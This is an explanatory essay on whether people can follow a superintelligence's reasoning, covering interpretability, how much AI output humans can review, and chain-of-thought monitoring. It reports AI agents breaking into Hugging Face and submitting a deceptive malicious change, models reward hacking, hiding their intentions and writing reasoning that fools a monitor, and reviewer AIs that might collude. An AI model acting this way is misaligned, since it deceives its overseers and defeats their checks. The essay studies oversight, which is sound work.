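# Can humans follow a superintelligence's reasoning and understand the concepts it thinks in?

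## What it would mean to follow a superintelligence's thinking

A superintelligence is a system that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety disagree about whether people could follow such a system's thinking. Suppose an engineering firm asks a superintelligence to design a new kind of power station. The system returns the drawings with a million pages of supporting calculations, simulations, intermediate conclusions, and rejected alternatives with the reasons for rejecting them. The firm's engineers have to decide whether to build the station, and they start by reading pages at random. Some pages contain stress calculations that any of the engineers could redo in ten minutes. Others depend on a quantity, introduced on page 40,212, that matches nothing they were taught.

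The statistician I. J. Good considered an "ultraintelligent machine" that would exceed human intellectual activity and help design still more capable machines, as Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recount in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026). The philosopher Nick Bostrom later defined superintelligence as performance far above the human level in all domains of cognition. Both descriptions concern what a system can do and leave open how it does it, so a superintelligence could in principle work entirely with concepts that people already have.

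The word "superintelligence" has recently become ambiguous in US official usage. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that, for now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. In US government documents from after that date, it may well refer to ordinary software such as a spam filter.

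The million pages are explicit reasoning, which is reasoning written in symbols that someone could read. Plans, proofs and chains of thought are also explicit reasoning. A chain of thought is the text that a reasoning model (a language model trained to work through problems in writing) produces for itself before it answers or acts.

### The text and the computation

A language model takes in words and puts out words, but in between it works on long lists of numbers called activations. An activation is the network's internal state at one point in its computation. Each layer of the network turns the lists it receives into new ones, and the last layer produces the next word. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to neural activity in a brain, which is also hard to decode.

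If someone asks Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, which month comes six months after August, it can answer "February". The reader sees only that word, not the arithmetic that produced it. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of such models, traces the steps. The network converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 back to a month. It holds each number as a set of positions on several circles, and each circle records the remainder after division by a fixed number. On the circle for 2, the sum is 0 + 0 = 0. On the circle for 5, it is 3 + 1 = 4. On the circle for 10, it is 8 + 6 = 14, which leaves 4. The network does these sums in parallel, and together with a larger circle for 100 they identify 14. The technical paper behind this account, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), reports that 28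 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, do such sums for several different tasks.

When the researchers pushed the activations around the circles, the month in the answer changed accordingly, which is good evidence that the network uses the circles. But they had to push with many times the natural strength, and Goodfire calls its own account "compelling, but incomplete". The model is also unreliable at adding months. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested it on sums up to 96 and found perfect accuracy when the sum was 12 or less, which excludes August plus six (8 + 6 = 14), but only 36.3% accuracy overall.

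Asking a model how it got its answer may not help. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), one internal path estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. When asked for its method, the model described the school procedure of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues more generally that a self-explanation comes from a further run of the network, after the answer, and that nothing guarantees this run involves whatever produced the answer.

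A model can use its chain of thought while working out an answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards, because it reads its own earlier words as it continues. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compared three successive training stages of one small model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on addition problems. When Dalton gave each version the written working of the others, all three did better with text from the final version than with text from the two earlier ones. So the written steps can contribute to the computation. How far we can rely on them as a complete record of it is a separate dispute.

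We therefore have to understand both the text and the computation, and each contains concepts. A concept, or abstraction, is a compressed description that keeps what matters for some purpose and drops the rest. To work out where a cannonball will land, an artilleryman uses its speed and angle and ignores its atoms. An ontology is the whole set of concepts a mind or model uses to describe the world. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago site, gives as examples an ontology of atoms and void, one of classical physics, and one of tables, chairs and people. It also says that an agent may have more than one ontology, as humans do. People usually learn each other's ontologies by talking, which requires the other party to be honest, have a language and already share the ontology in rough outline.

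Lacking a word for a concept is weak evidence that people can't understand it. Russian speakers must choose between one word for lighter blue and another for darker blue. English has a single term for both, but English speakers can still tell the shades apart. Similarly, Llama uses circles to represent the number 14, which looks odd but is a technique mathematicians have long called Fourier decomposition.

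### Four grades of understanding

An engineer who claims to understand the million pages could mean any of four things. She may be able to check that each step follows from the ones before it. She may be able to restate the argument in her own words, including which parts the conclusion depends on most. She may be able to predict what the system will conclude in a case it has not yet dealt with. Or she may know what to change, in the premises or in the machine, to get a different result.

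Checking can come without the other three. Take a short proof that 641 divides 2³² + 1, which is 4,294,967,297:

- 5 × 2⁷ is 640, one less than 641. So its fourth power, 5⁴ × 2²⁸, leaves remainder 1 on division by 641.
- 5⁴ is 625, which is 2⁴ less than 641. So 5⁴ × 2²⁸ leaves the same remainder as −2⁴ × 2²⁸, which is −2³².
- Therefore 1 and −2³² leave the same remainder, and 641 divides the difference between them, 2³² + 1.

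Someone who has a calculator and knows the rules for remainders can confirm every line of the proof. But they may not know why anyone would think of writing 641 in those two ways, whether the same method would help with 2⁶⁴ + 1, or which line to change to try another divisor.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) measures how well people can predict a model's answers from its explanations. A person sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and uses them to form a mental model. The paper treats this mental model as a function that gives, for each new question, either the answer the person expects or "cannot tell". A good explanation should let the person predict the model's answers to many new questions, and those predictions should be correct. Suppose a model answers that bats are warm-blooded and explains that all mammals are. A reader can then predict what it will say about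 dolphins, but not what it will say about pigeons.

The dolphin example also shows a weakness in the test, because most readers would have guessed the answer without an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore asks for the prediction twice, first from the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and then with the explanation added. It credits the explanation only with the improvement. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran a similar two-phase test with human users and with language models as judges. A person could do well on either test from the text alone, without following the model's computation.

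The clearest small example of changing a model's reasoning comes from Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude first activates an internal pattern for Texas, which leads it to Austin. The researchers had found this intermediate step and knew what changing it would do. When they replaced the Texas pattern with the one for California, Claude answered Sacramento.

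Reading an internal state does not always bring that kind of control. Dalton trained simple classifiers, called probes, that could recover the carries in an addition from a model's activations. He then tried to flip a carry inside the model, using pairs of problems in which the flip should change exactly one digit of the answer. One method, which learns what part of an activation to swap, produced the predicted answer in 1 of 64 cases for the earliest version of the model and 8 of 64 for the final one. Another method, which copied whole activations from one problem to the other, failed on all 64 of its test pairs. Dalton leaves open whether the model spreads the carry over many places or the experiments intervened in the wrong ones.

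The reverse may also happen. Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers could locate an internal pattern, switch it on and off and measure its effects without having an adequate way to say what it represents. They offer this as a possibility to test by experiment. If they are right, people can change a pattern without being able to restate it, and the four grades are not a sequence in which each requires the one before it.

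### Length and unfamiliar concepts

There are two quite different reasons why the engineers might fail, and an example of each alone helps to keep them apart.

The first example is a list of a billion whole numbers with a total at the bottom. Checking the total takes only primary-school addition, so the only obstacle is the list's length. One person spending five seconds on each number, without sleep, would need about 158 years. Dividing the list among a thousand people would cut that to about two months, plus a little time to add up their subtotals.

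Even a short proof can be hard to follow if it uses an unfamiliar concept. For example, nobody can press a round drumskin onto its own rim without tearing it, if every point of the rim has to stay where it is. The proof is that such a map would make the identity on the fundamental group of the circle factor through the trivial group. Readers who have never studied topology learn nothing from this one-sentence proof, and adding more such readers would not help, because none of them knows what the fundamental group is. The fundamental group records how loops wind round a hole. Loops in the rim can wind round its hole, but the whole drumskin has no hole. A student who has spent a few weeks on the subject finds the proof close to obvious.

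*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives a similar example on a larger scale. A present-day physicist who arrived in the year 500 with modern electronics would have great trouble explaining how they worked. The explanation need not be long by modern standards, but the listeners would first have to learn several centuries of physics.

In practice, reducing one of the two obstacles can increase the other. An author can remove the phrase "fundamental group" from the drumskin proof by spelling out the definition at each use, but the sentence then grows to pages. Conversely, a good new concept can greatly shorten a calculation. An engineer who says they cannot follow page 600,000 might therefore need more time, more colleagues or a course of study, and we cannot tell which from the complaint alone.

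Superhuman results do not by themselves imply unfamiliar concepts. Pierucci and colleagues separate systems that exceed people at recognisable tasks, systems that produce ideas people were unlikely to reach but can grasp once they see them, and systems that use xeno-representations, their term for distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. The fundamental group was once a new idea, and students now learn it. It is an open question whether people can learn every useful concept in this way. The natural abstractions hypothesis, which holds that the world pushes most minds towards the same concepts, is also unsettled.

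### Why people want an answer

The firm's engineers want to know whether they can trust the design. Anthropic gives a related reason for looking inside its models, which is that people who could see the mechanism could check whether a model is aligned with human values and worthy of trust. Checking the written steps partly achieves this if they include every step that matters. Explanations in unfamiliar concepts make trust harder to establish. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* points out that such explanations would make it easy for a system to lie or mislead.

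People also want to correct such systems. If the design has a fault, or the system pursues something its owners did not intend, someone has to know what to change and what else that change will affect. The experiments on Texas and on the carries show how much the results of such changes can differ, even in small models.

The remaining reason to follow a superintelligence's thinking is to learn from it. In a Google DeepMind position paper, *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should teach its users in conversation, keeping track of what each of them knows and where they are confused. In their imagined example, a chess program introduces a concept that no player has, calls it "super_chess_37", and sets puzzles just beyond the student's present ability. The goal is for the student to be able to restate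 the concept and use it in new positions, since a student who could only check the program's moves would gain little. Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and they consider direct inspection of the model's internals a better fit for high-stakes safety work.

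## The argument that tracing the reasoning would take too long

The power-station firm could read its million pages. At 500 words a page, that is 500 million words, which one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would finish in about 17 years. A hundred engineers sharing the work would need two months, a tolerable delay for a power station. The argument from time is that a superintelligence would produce far more than a million pages, and would keep producing more while people read.

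Nobody seems to have published this argument whole, but parts of it appear in several places, and one can reconstruct it from four premises:

1. The reasoning that leads to a superintelligence, and the reasoning it then produces, is vast and keeps growing.
2. People read at a roughly fixed speed.
3. No shortcut, such as a sample or a summary, keeps what the reader needs.
4. Nobody who has a working system will wait for the readers to finish.

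The first two premises alone imply only that unread text accumulates, but all four together imply that people would act on conclusions when no human had followed the reasoning behind them.

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, comes closest to stating the second and fourth premises. It suggests that AIs only as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people, which would mean doing a year's work in about twelve days. It also says that such AIs could ask humans for advice, but that this might eventually be too slow to be viable. The paper is about handing decisions to AIs in general, and it does not say how long their reasoning would take to read.

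Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes the same pressure today. Human code review has become a bottleneck as the company's staff push through more AI-written code. Anthropic explains this by Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If review takes a tenth of a project's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project goes only ten times faster, and any further gain has to come from spending less time on review.

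### More text or harder text

The argument has two versions, one based on length and the other on unfamiliar concepts. In the first, the reasoning uses concepts that people already have, but there is too much of it. A team can divide the reasoning among its members, as with the list of a billion numbers.

In the learning version of the argument, each generation of systems works with concepts built on those of the previous generation, so people must learn one generation's concepts before they can start on the next. Suppose that a new generation arrives every two months and that its concepts take a good student six months to learn. Ten generations would arrive in 20 months, but the student would need five years to learn their concepts. Adding a thousand students wouldn't shorten that time, because each would have to learn the same concepts in the same order.

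The learning version is harder to answer by hiring people, but it depends on a stronger assumption, that nobody can skip anything. Students of arithmetic don't first learn to multiply in Roman numerals, because a later notation made that skill unnecessary. Textbooks also leave out most of the failed attempts that led to a result. And people can specialise, provided that the concepts in one field don't depend on all the concepts in the others. Nobody has yet had to learn a superintelligence's concepts, so we don't know how long it would take.

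### The size of the backlog

We can at least do the arithmetic for the version of the argument about volume. A token, the unit in which language models read and write, is about three-quarters of an English word. A person who reads 250 words a minute therefore reads about 20,000 tokens an hour, or 40 million in a working year of 2,000 hours. We will call 40 million tokens a reader-year.

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to company figures in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic does not say how fast they write, but *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates the speed of a typical language model from its hardware. Producing one token takes at least 200 large matrix multiplications in sequence, each lasting about 100 microseconds. That makes 20 milliseconds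 per token, or 50 tokens a second. The estimate is fairly old and real speeds vary, but it is good enough for an order-of-magnitude figure.

At that speed, 30,000 agents write 1.5 million tokens a second, or about 130 billion a day. Reading one day's output would take about 3,200 reader-years. If Anthropic employed 100 full-time readers, they would read about one token in 12,000, counting what the agents write on weekends and holidays. To read everything, the company would need almost 1.2 million readers, or about forty for each agent.

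Agents spend some of their time waiting for programs to run, and much of what they write is probably repetitive. But even if they wrote only a tenth as much, the hundred readers would still see less than a thousandth of it.

The backlog also grows. Suppose that agents produce *r* tokens a month at the start, that this rate doubles every *d* months, and that the readers cover *c* tokens a month. Adding up the output over *t* months and subtracting what people have read gives the backlog:

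B(t) = (r × d / ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1) − c × t

The formula holds as long as the agents write at least as fast as people read. Take a team that exactly keeps up today, so that *r* equals *c*. Dividing the backlog by *c* shows how much reading time the team has fallen behind:

| Output doubles every | Behind after one year | Behind after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.4 years | 28 years |
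| 8 months | 9 months | 4.7 years |
| 12 months | 5 months | 2.3 years |

Hiring can keep the share of output that people read from falling only if the number of readers doubles as often as the output does. If output doubles every four months, Anthropic's hypothetical 100 readers would have to grow to 6,400 within two years to keep reading one token in 12,000.

It is unclear which row of the table applies. The four-month figure comes from Anthropic, which says the length of tasks AI systems can reliably complete has been doubling about that often. But length here means how long the tasks would take a person, which doesn't directly measure how much text the systems produce. Other signs point to fast growth. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company warns that lines of code overstate productivity. OpenAI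 reported in September 2026 that its researchers' use of coding agents was increasing rapidly, and it hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A superintelligence might write less than current systems do, either because it needs fewer steps or because it does more of its work in activations rather than in text. People would then have less to read, but they would have to examine the network's internal computation, which takes far more labour per token.

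### Two organisations with too much to read

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks found a way to message one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let three outside researchers work at its offices for a total of six days to find out what the agents had done and why. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a frank account of how they worked through the material.

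They had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even if they averaged only one million tokens, one person would need more than 32 years to read them all. Three people reading eight hours a day for six days would cover about 2.9 million tokens, which might be the length of a single transcript.

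So the researchers gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents, which often managed sub-agents, looked for patterns and picked out a few passages for people to inspect. OpenAI eventually raised the team's usage limit to 400 million tokens a minute, which is as much text as one person would take ten years to read. METR puts the cost at roughly $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI supplied free.

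The AI readers themselves wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which would take one person more than 30 hours to read, and they often failed to highlight the most important findings. One missed a large amount of data when it prepared a figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers tried to check the work against the originals, but a single message or line of reasoning was hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context.

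Part of the difficulty was vocabulary, because the agents had developed their own terms in less than a week of talking to one another. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen the answer to its task by a route that it expected the scorer to reject. The researchers first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. This is a small example of the learning version, though these terms were nicknames and shorthand, which anyone can pick up with enough context.

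METR says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. It also says a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help.

Ordinary software companies face a milder form of the problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within twelve months. The measure of output was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reads before they go in. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, and adjusts for company-wide trends using colleagues whose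 AI use did not change in the same months. Its main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level.

The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, partly for other reasons. The number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company responded as METR did:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
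|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three reviews a month while approving roughly twice as many changes without comment. So people coped with the extra volume by reading less closely or not at all. These review figures are trends within one company and lack the before-and-after comparison that supports the output estimate.

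He and colleagues report evidence against a sudden drop in code quality. The share of changes the company had to reverse stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But they warn that both measures miss many defects, outages and later maintenance problems. Most code also has an advantage over a superintelligence's plans, because a company can run it, see it fail and put the old version back.

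### Whether readers need all of it

Both organisations learned something without reading everything. The third premise is that the parts they skipped may have contained what they needed. Whether that is true depends on what they wanted to know.

Sampling works well for finding anything common. If a fraction *p* of pages contains a fault, the chance that *n* randomly chosen pages include at least one faulty page is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When 1% of pages are faulty, 300 pages give a 95% chance of finding a faulty one, whether the report has ten thousand pages or ten billion. METR used sampling to check whether its transcripts were complete. It picked 100 messages at random from a message board, looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one, and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

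A random sample will probably miss a rare fault. If one page in a million contains the error that would make the power station explode, a sample of 300 pages has a 0.03% chance of including it. Anthropic runs an automated monitor that checks every action its agents propose, and Mint reports that the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. A person sampling decisions at random would need to look at about 141,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing a blocked one. A system that was hiding something would presumably make it even rarer.

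Summaries have a different weakness, because whoever writes one has to decide what matters. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private code repository under an innocuous description. METR reports that the AI-written account of this did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The account included all the events, but it would have misled readers about whether the agent had been dishonest.

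The best objection to the third premise is that a long search often has a short result. The proof that 641 divides 2³² + 1 takes three lines. Someone looking for a divisor by trying each prime in turn would fail 115 times before reaching 641, but a person checking the answer doesn't have to read those failed attempts. Similarly, the engineers can test whether the power station will withstand an earthquake without studying the designs that the superintelligence rejected.

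This doesn't work for every conclusion. If the system also claims that its design is the cheapest possible, the claim depends on all the designs it rejected, and a single wrong rejection could make it false. A sound result also doesn't show why the system chose it. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. The researchers needed the agents' reasoning to find that out, because either motive could have led to the same break-in.

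Another, more theoretical defence of the third premise appeals to computational irreducibility, the idea that the quickest way to find out what some systems will do is to carry out every step. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *On AI "Black Boxes"* applies this idea to neural networks and suggests that they will remain fundamentally inscrutable to human reason. If a superintelligence's reasoning were irreducible in this sense, nobody could work out its conclusions in advance without doing all the same work.

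Irreducibility would be a serious obstacle to predicting the system, but a smaller one to checking its answers. Even if the search for a divisor had no shortcut, the three-line proof would still be valid. A system can also be unpredictable in detail but predictable in some respect that people care about. Nobody can follow every molecule of air in a tyre, but a gauge can measure the pressure. Irreducibility therefore supports the third premise if the question is exactly what a system will conclude, but leaves the premise open for narrower questions.

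### Reading with the help of AI

The obvious way to handle the volume is to have AI systems do the reading, as METR did. Anthropic does this routinely. Besides the monitor that can block actions, a second automated system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a human each week. If those 50 transcripts averaged 100,000 tokens each, six or seven full-time readers could finish them in a week. This makes the human part of the work manageable, but it depends heavily on the software that selects the 50 cases.

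Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long argued that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, reject this solution in *Why not just read the AI’s thoughts?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that people in the industry, including a handful of lab leaders, have objected that a deceptive AI would have to think at least once that deceiving its operators would be useful, and that people would notice. If there were too many thoughts for people to monitor, the objection goes, other AIs could monitor them.

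Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if brilliant human scientists can't work out what an AI is thinking, weak AIs will probably have trouble too. An AI clever enough to do it is likely to be dangerous itself, and may not do exactly what people ask. They call this a "chicken-and-egg problem", because people would need a trustworthy AI before they could check whether an AI was trustworthy.

METR's experience partly supports this reply. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that read the transcripts, was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The researchers noticed no specific case of lying, but they were not confident that they would have detected it.

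The dilemma's weak point is its assumption that reading takes nearly as much ability as writing. This is false for the divisor proof, which a pocket calculator can help to check, and it may be false for much of science and engineering. It is more plausible for plans whose merits depend on judgement. People can also get some use from a reader they don't trust by planting known faults in the text and counting how many it finds, or by comparing the reports of several models from different companies. These precautions work better against a careless reader than against a dishonest one, which might recognise the test or collude with the system it is reading. Debate and amplification, which use AI to help people judge questions that would otherwise be too hard for them, are attempts to depend less on the reader's honesty.

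Even an honest automated reviewer can miss errors. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai and found that its automated code reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them. That is useful, since the company's engineers had missed them, but the reviewer would still have missed about two-thirds.

Yudkowsky and Soares also object, on grounds other than time, that being able to read a mind is still far from understanding it in detail or knowing how to change it. Suppose people could read an AI's thoughts well enough to set off an alarm whenever it thought about deceiving them. Developers might then train the AI until the alarm stopped, which could teach it to hide such thoughts without removing them. On another page, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they say that researchers mostly study what an AI is thinking, and that why it thinks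 so is harder to work out. If they are right, a firm with 1.2 million excellent readers would still not know how to deal with the problems it found.

### Whether anyone would wait

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that everyone would stop when an alarm went off. This fourth premise is a prediction about what companies and governments will choose to do, so they could make it false by all stopping.

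There are reasons to expect that developers won't take the time. Redwood Research would much prefer to buy more time for safety work before handing decisions to AIs, but it plans mainly for a rushed handover. Ideally, it thinks, developers would have to demonstrate safety before each further advance, but it considers this unlikely. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also says that the systems needed to verify this do not yet exist, and that a pause by one company alone would mostly change who is in front.

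The claim that "nobody will wait" is already too strong. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident, and that the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic called in September 2026 for a slower pace. President Trump, however, dismissed fears about the technology as a hoax and rejected the idea of new rules. It would help to know whether human overseers are falling behind, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that existing data may not capture this. It proposes ways to track it, such as recording how researchers divide their time.

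If the volume version of the argument is true, a delay would achieve very little by itself. If Anthropic switched off all 30,000 agents tonight, a hundred people would need 32 years to read what the agents wrote today. Even during a long pause, people would still have to choose what to read and keep making AI readers more reliable. If the learning version is true, a delay would achieve much more. In a year, the student in the earlier example could master two generations of concepts, and so could everyone else who took the course.

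## Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

Reading all this text is useful only if it is related to how the system reached its conclusions. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four things an overseer might see: the network's internal computation, the raw chain of thought, a processed version such as a summary, and an explanation for the user. Each step away from the computation can lose information or add distortions. The power-station firm's million pages are an explanation for the user, so they are the furthest from the computation. Most of the experiments below concern raw chains of thought, which OpenAI, for one, has hidden from its customers since its first reasoning model.

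### Faithfulness, legibility and monitorability

Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Li and colleagues count a single step as faithful only if the network's activations encode the step's content and this encoding helps cause the output. Legibility is how easily a human can understand the text. Monitorability is how well a reader, human or machine, can use the text to predict or detect important properties of the model's behaviour. It depends on both the reader and the property. For example, the same text might make it obvious that a model cheated but not show why.

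*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) proposes a score that multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. OpenAI now uses this score. A monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing.

Any of the three properties can fail while the other two hold. Suppose a coding model writes in plain English that it will fake its test results because the deadline is close. Anyone can read this and catch the cheating, but if the deadline had no effect on the model's choice, the stated reason is unfaithful. Now suppose the model instead writes its true reasons in a shorthand it picked up in training. The text isn't legible to people, but another AI that knows the shorthand may catch the cheating every time.

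One real case comes close to a failure of monitorability alone. Li and colleagues asked three open models whether pieces of code had security flaws. One model claimed that a stray null character, which marks the end of a string in the C language, would make a program reserve too little memory. This is wrong because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null. A jury of three OpenAI models saw the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer, and unanimously accepted the claim. Over 59 test cases from that model, the jury chose exactly the right label 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%.

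The reasoning in these cases was readable, and modest evidence suggests it was connected to the model's computation. When the researchers suppressed an internal pattern linked to spotting a vulnerability, the model's verdict changed in 15 of the 59 cases. Suppressing random patterns changed the verdict in between 5 and 11 cases.

### Why models write down intermediate results

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. For each new token, the model starts again at the bottom of the stack. Each layer can look up only what the layer below it stored for earlier tokens. So a result that emerges at the top can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down.

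Suppose a model has 60 layers, each layer can do one step of a calculation, and the calculation has 600 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. One pass covers 60 steps, so the model needs ten passes and must write something down at least nine times before the last pass. Real layers don't each do exactly one step, and a model may find a shortcut that does many steps in parallel, so it is hard to predict which problems are too long for one pass.

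Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, make the argument precise by defining a network's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without interpretable intermediate steps. They calculate upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models, though a model may do much less unwritten reasoning than the limits allow.

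The serial argument explains why intermediate results end up in the text, but not why the text is in English or why it should be candid. Those features come from training. Models first learn from human writing, and developers then reward them for reaching good outcomes. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, says in *An Alien Mind* that if developers reward only the outcome, the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning. He says OpenAI hid the chains of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly so that nobody would be tempted to train the reasoning to look good.

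In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one model to monitor another, o3-mini, for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. They found that reading the chain of thought could work far better than watching actions and outputs alone. GPT-4o monitored o3-mini effectively despite being the weaker model, which suggests that a reader need not be as capable as the writer. However, both models are far from superintelligent.

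### Tests with hints

The usual test of faithfulness is to ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as "I think the answer is A". If the hint changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that such hints influenced answers without appearing in the explanations, as *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) recounts. According to *TRACE* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that newer reasoning models mentioned the hints they had used less than half the time.

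Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that the questions in these tests were easy enough for the model to answer without writing anything, so the chain of thought could be a justification of an answer it already had. They also argued that when a task is too hard to do without writing, the text has to contain the real reasoning. In their own experiments on such tasks, they found perfect or nearly perfect monitorability.

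Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this explanation on medical diagnosis and found it incomplete. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, patient records with 22 attributes and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain of thought. Then they deleted one attribute at a time and sampled a thousand or more chains of thought with and without that attribute.

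Let *p*₁ be the chance of a correct diagnosis with the attribute and *p*₀ the chance without it. The share of correct answers that the attribute must have influenced is then at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If a model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't, R is 20%. A good set of chains of thought should therefore credit the patient's sex in at least a fifth of the correct answers. If they credit it in only 2%, the score is 2/20, or 0.1.

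In the actual experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers on average, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never credited either, and both scores were close to zero. An AI judge labeled whether the chains of thought gave credit, and its labels matched the researchers' about 93% to 95% of the time.

Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model did the difficult work in writing and added the effect of the patient's sex only at the end. They took chains of thought from records without the attribute, stopped them where the model had settled on an answer, and only then added the attribute to the record. This produced just 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. So these attributes work mostly by changing what the model writes, although the model doesn't mention them. A doctor who considers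 different diseases for men and women may do something similar without noticing.

The tasks are harmless and the models fairly small, the largest with 31 billion parameters. The method also can't show whether an attribute influenced any one answer. Bürger and colleagues still expect monitoring to work when a model has to spend many consecutive steps mainly on what the monitor is meant to detect. This would explain why Emmons and colleagues got good results. It would also mean readers are much more likely to find a long plan than a slight bias.

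### Pressure on the text and drift from ordinary language

Developers can damage a chain of thought by training it directly. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when the company penalised a model for "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued and the model stopped stating its intentions.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) describes a small model that had to translate mathematics into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Part of its reward depended on a monitor that read only its reasoning. The model learned to write reasoning that looked like an honest attempt and named the relevant inequality. The monitor passed the submission, although its code contained three trivial statements unrelated to the problem.

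Some kinds of pressure may be harmless. Developers often train models to reason more briefly because tokens cost money. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports that this does not always make the written reasoning less faithful or harder to monitor.

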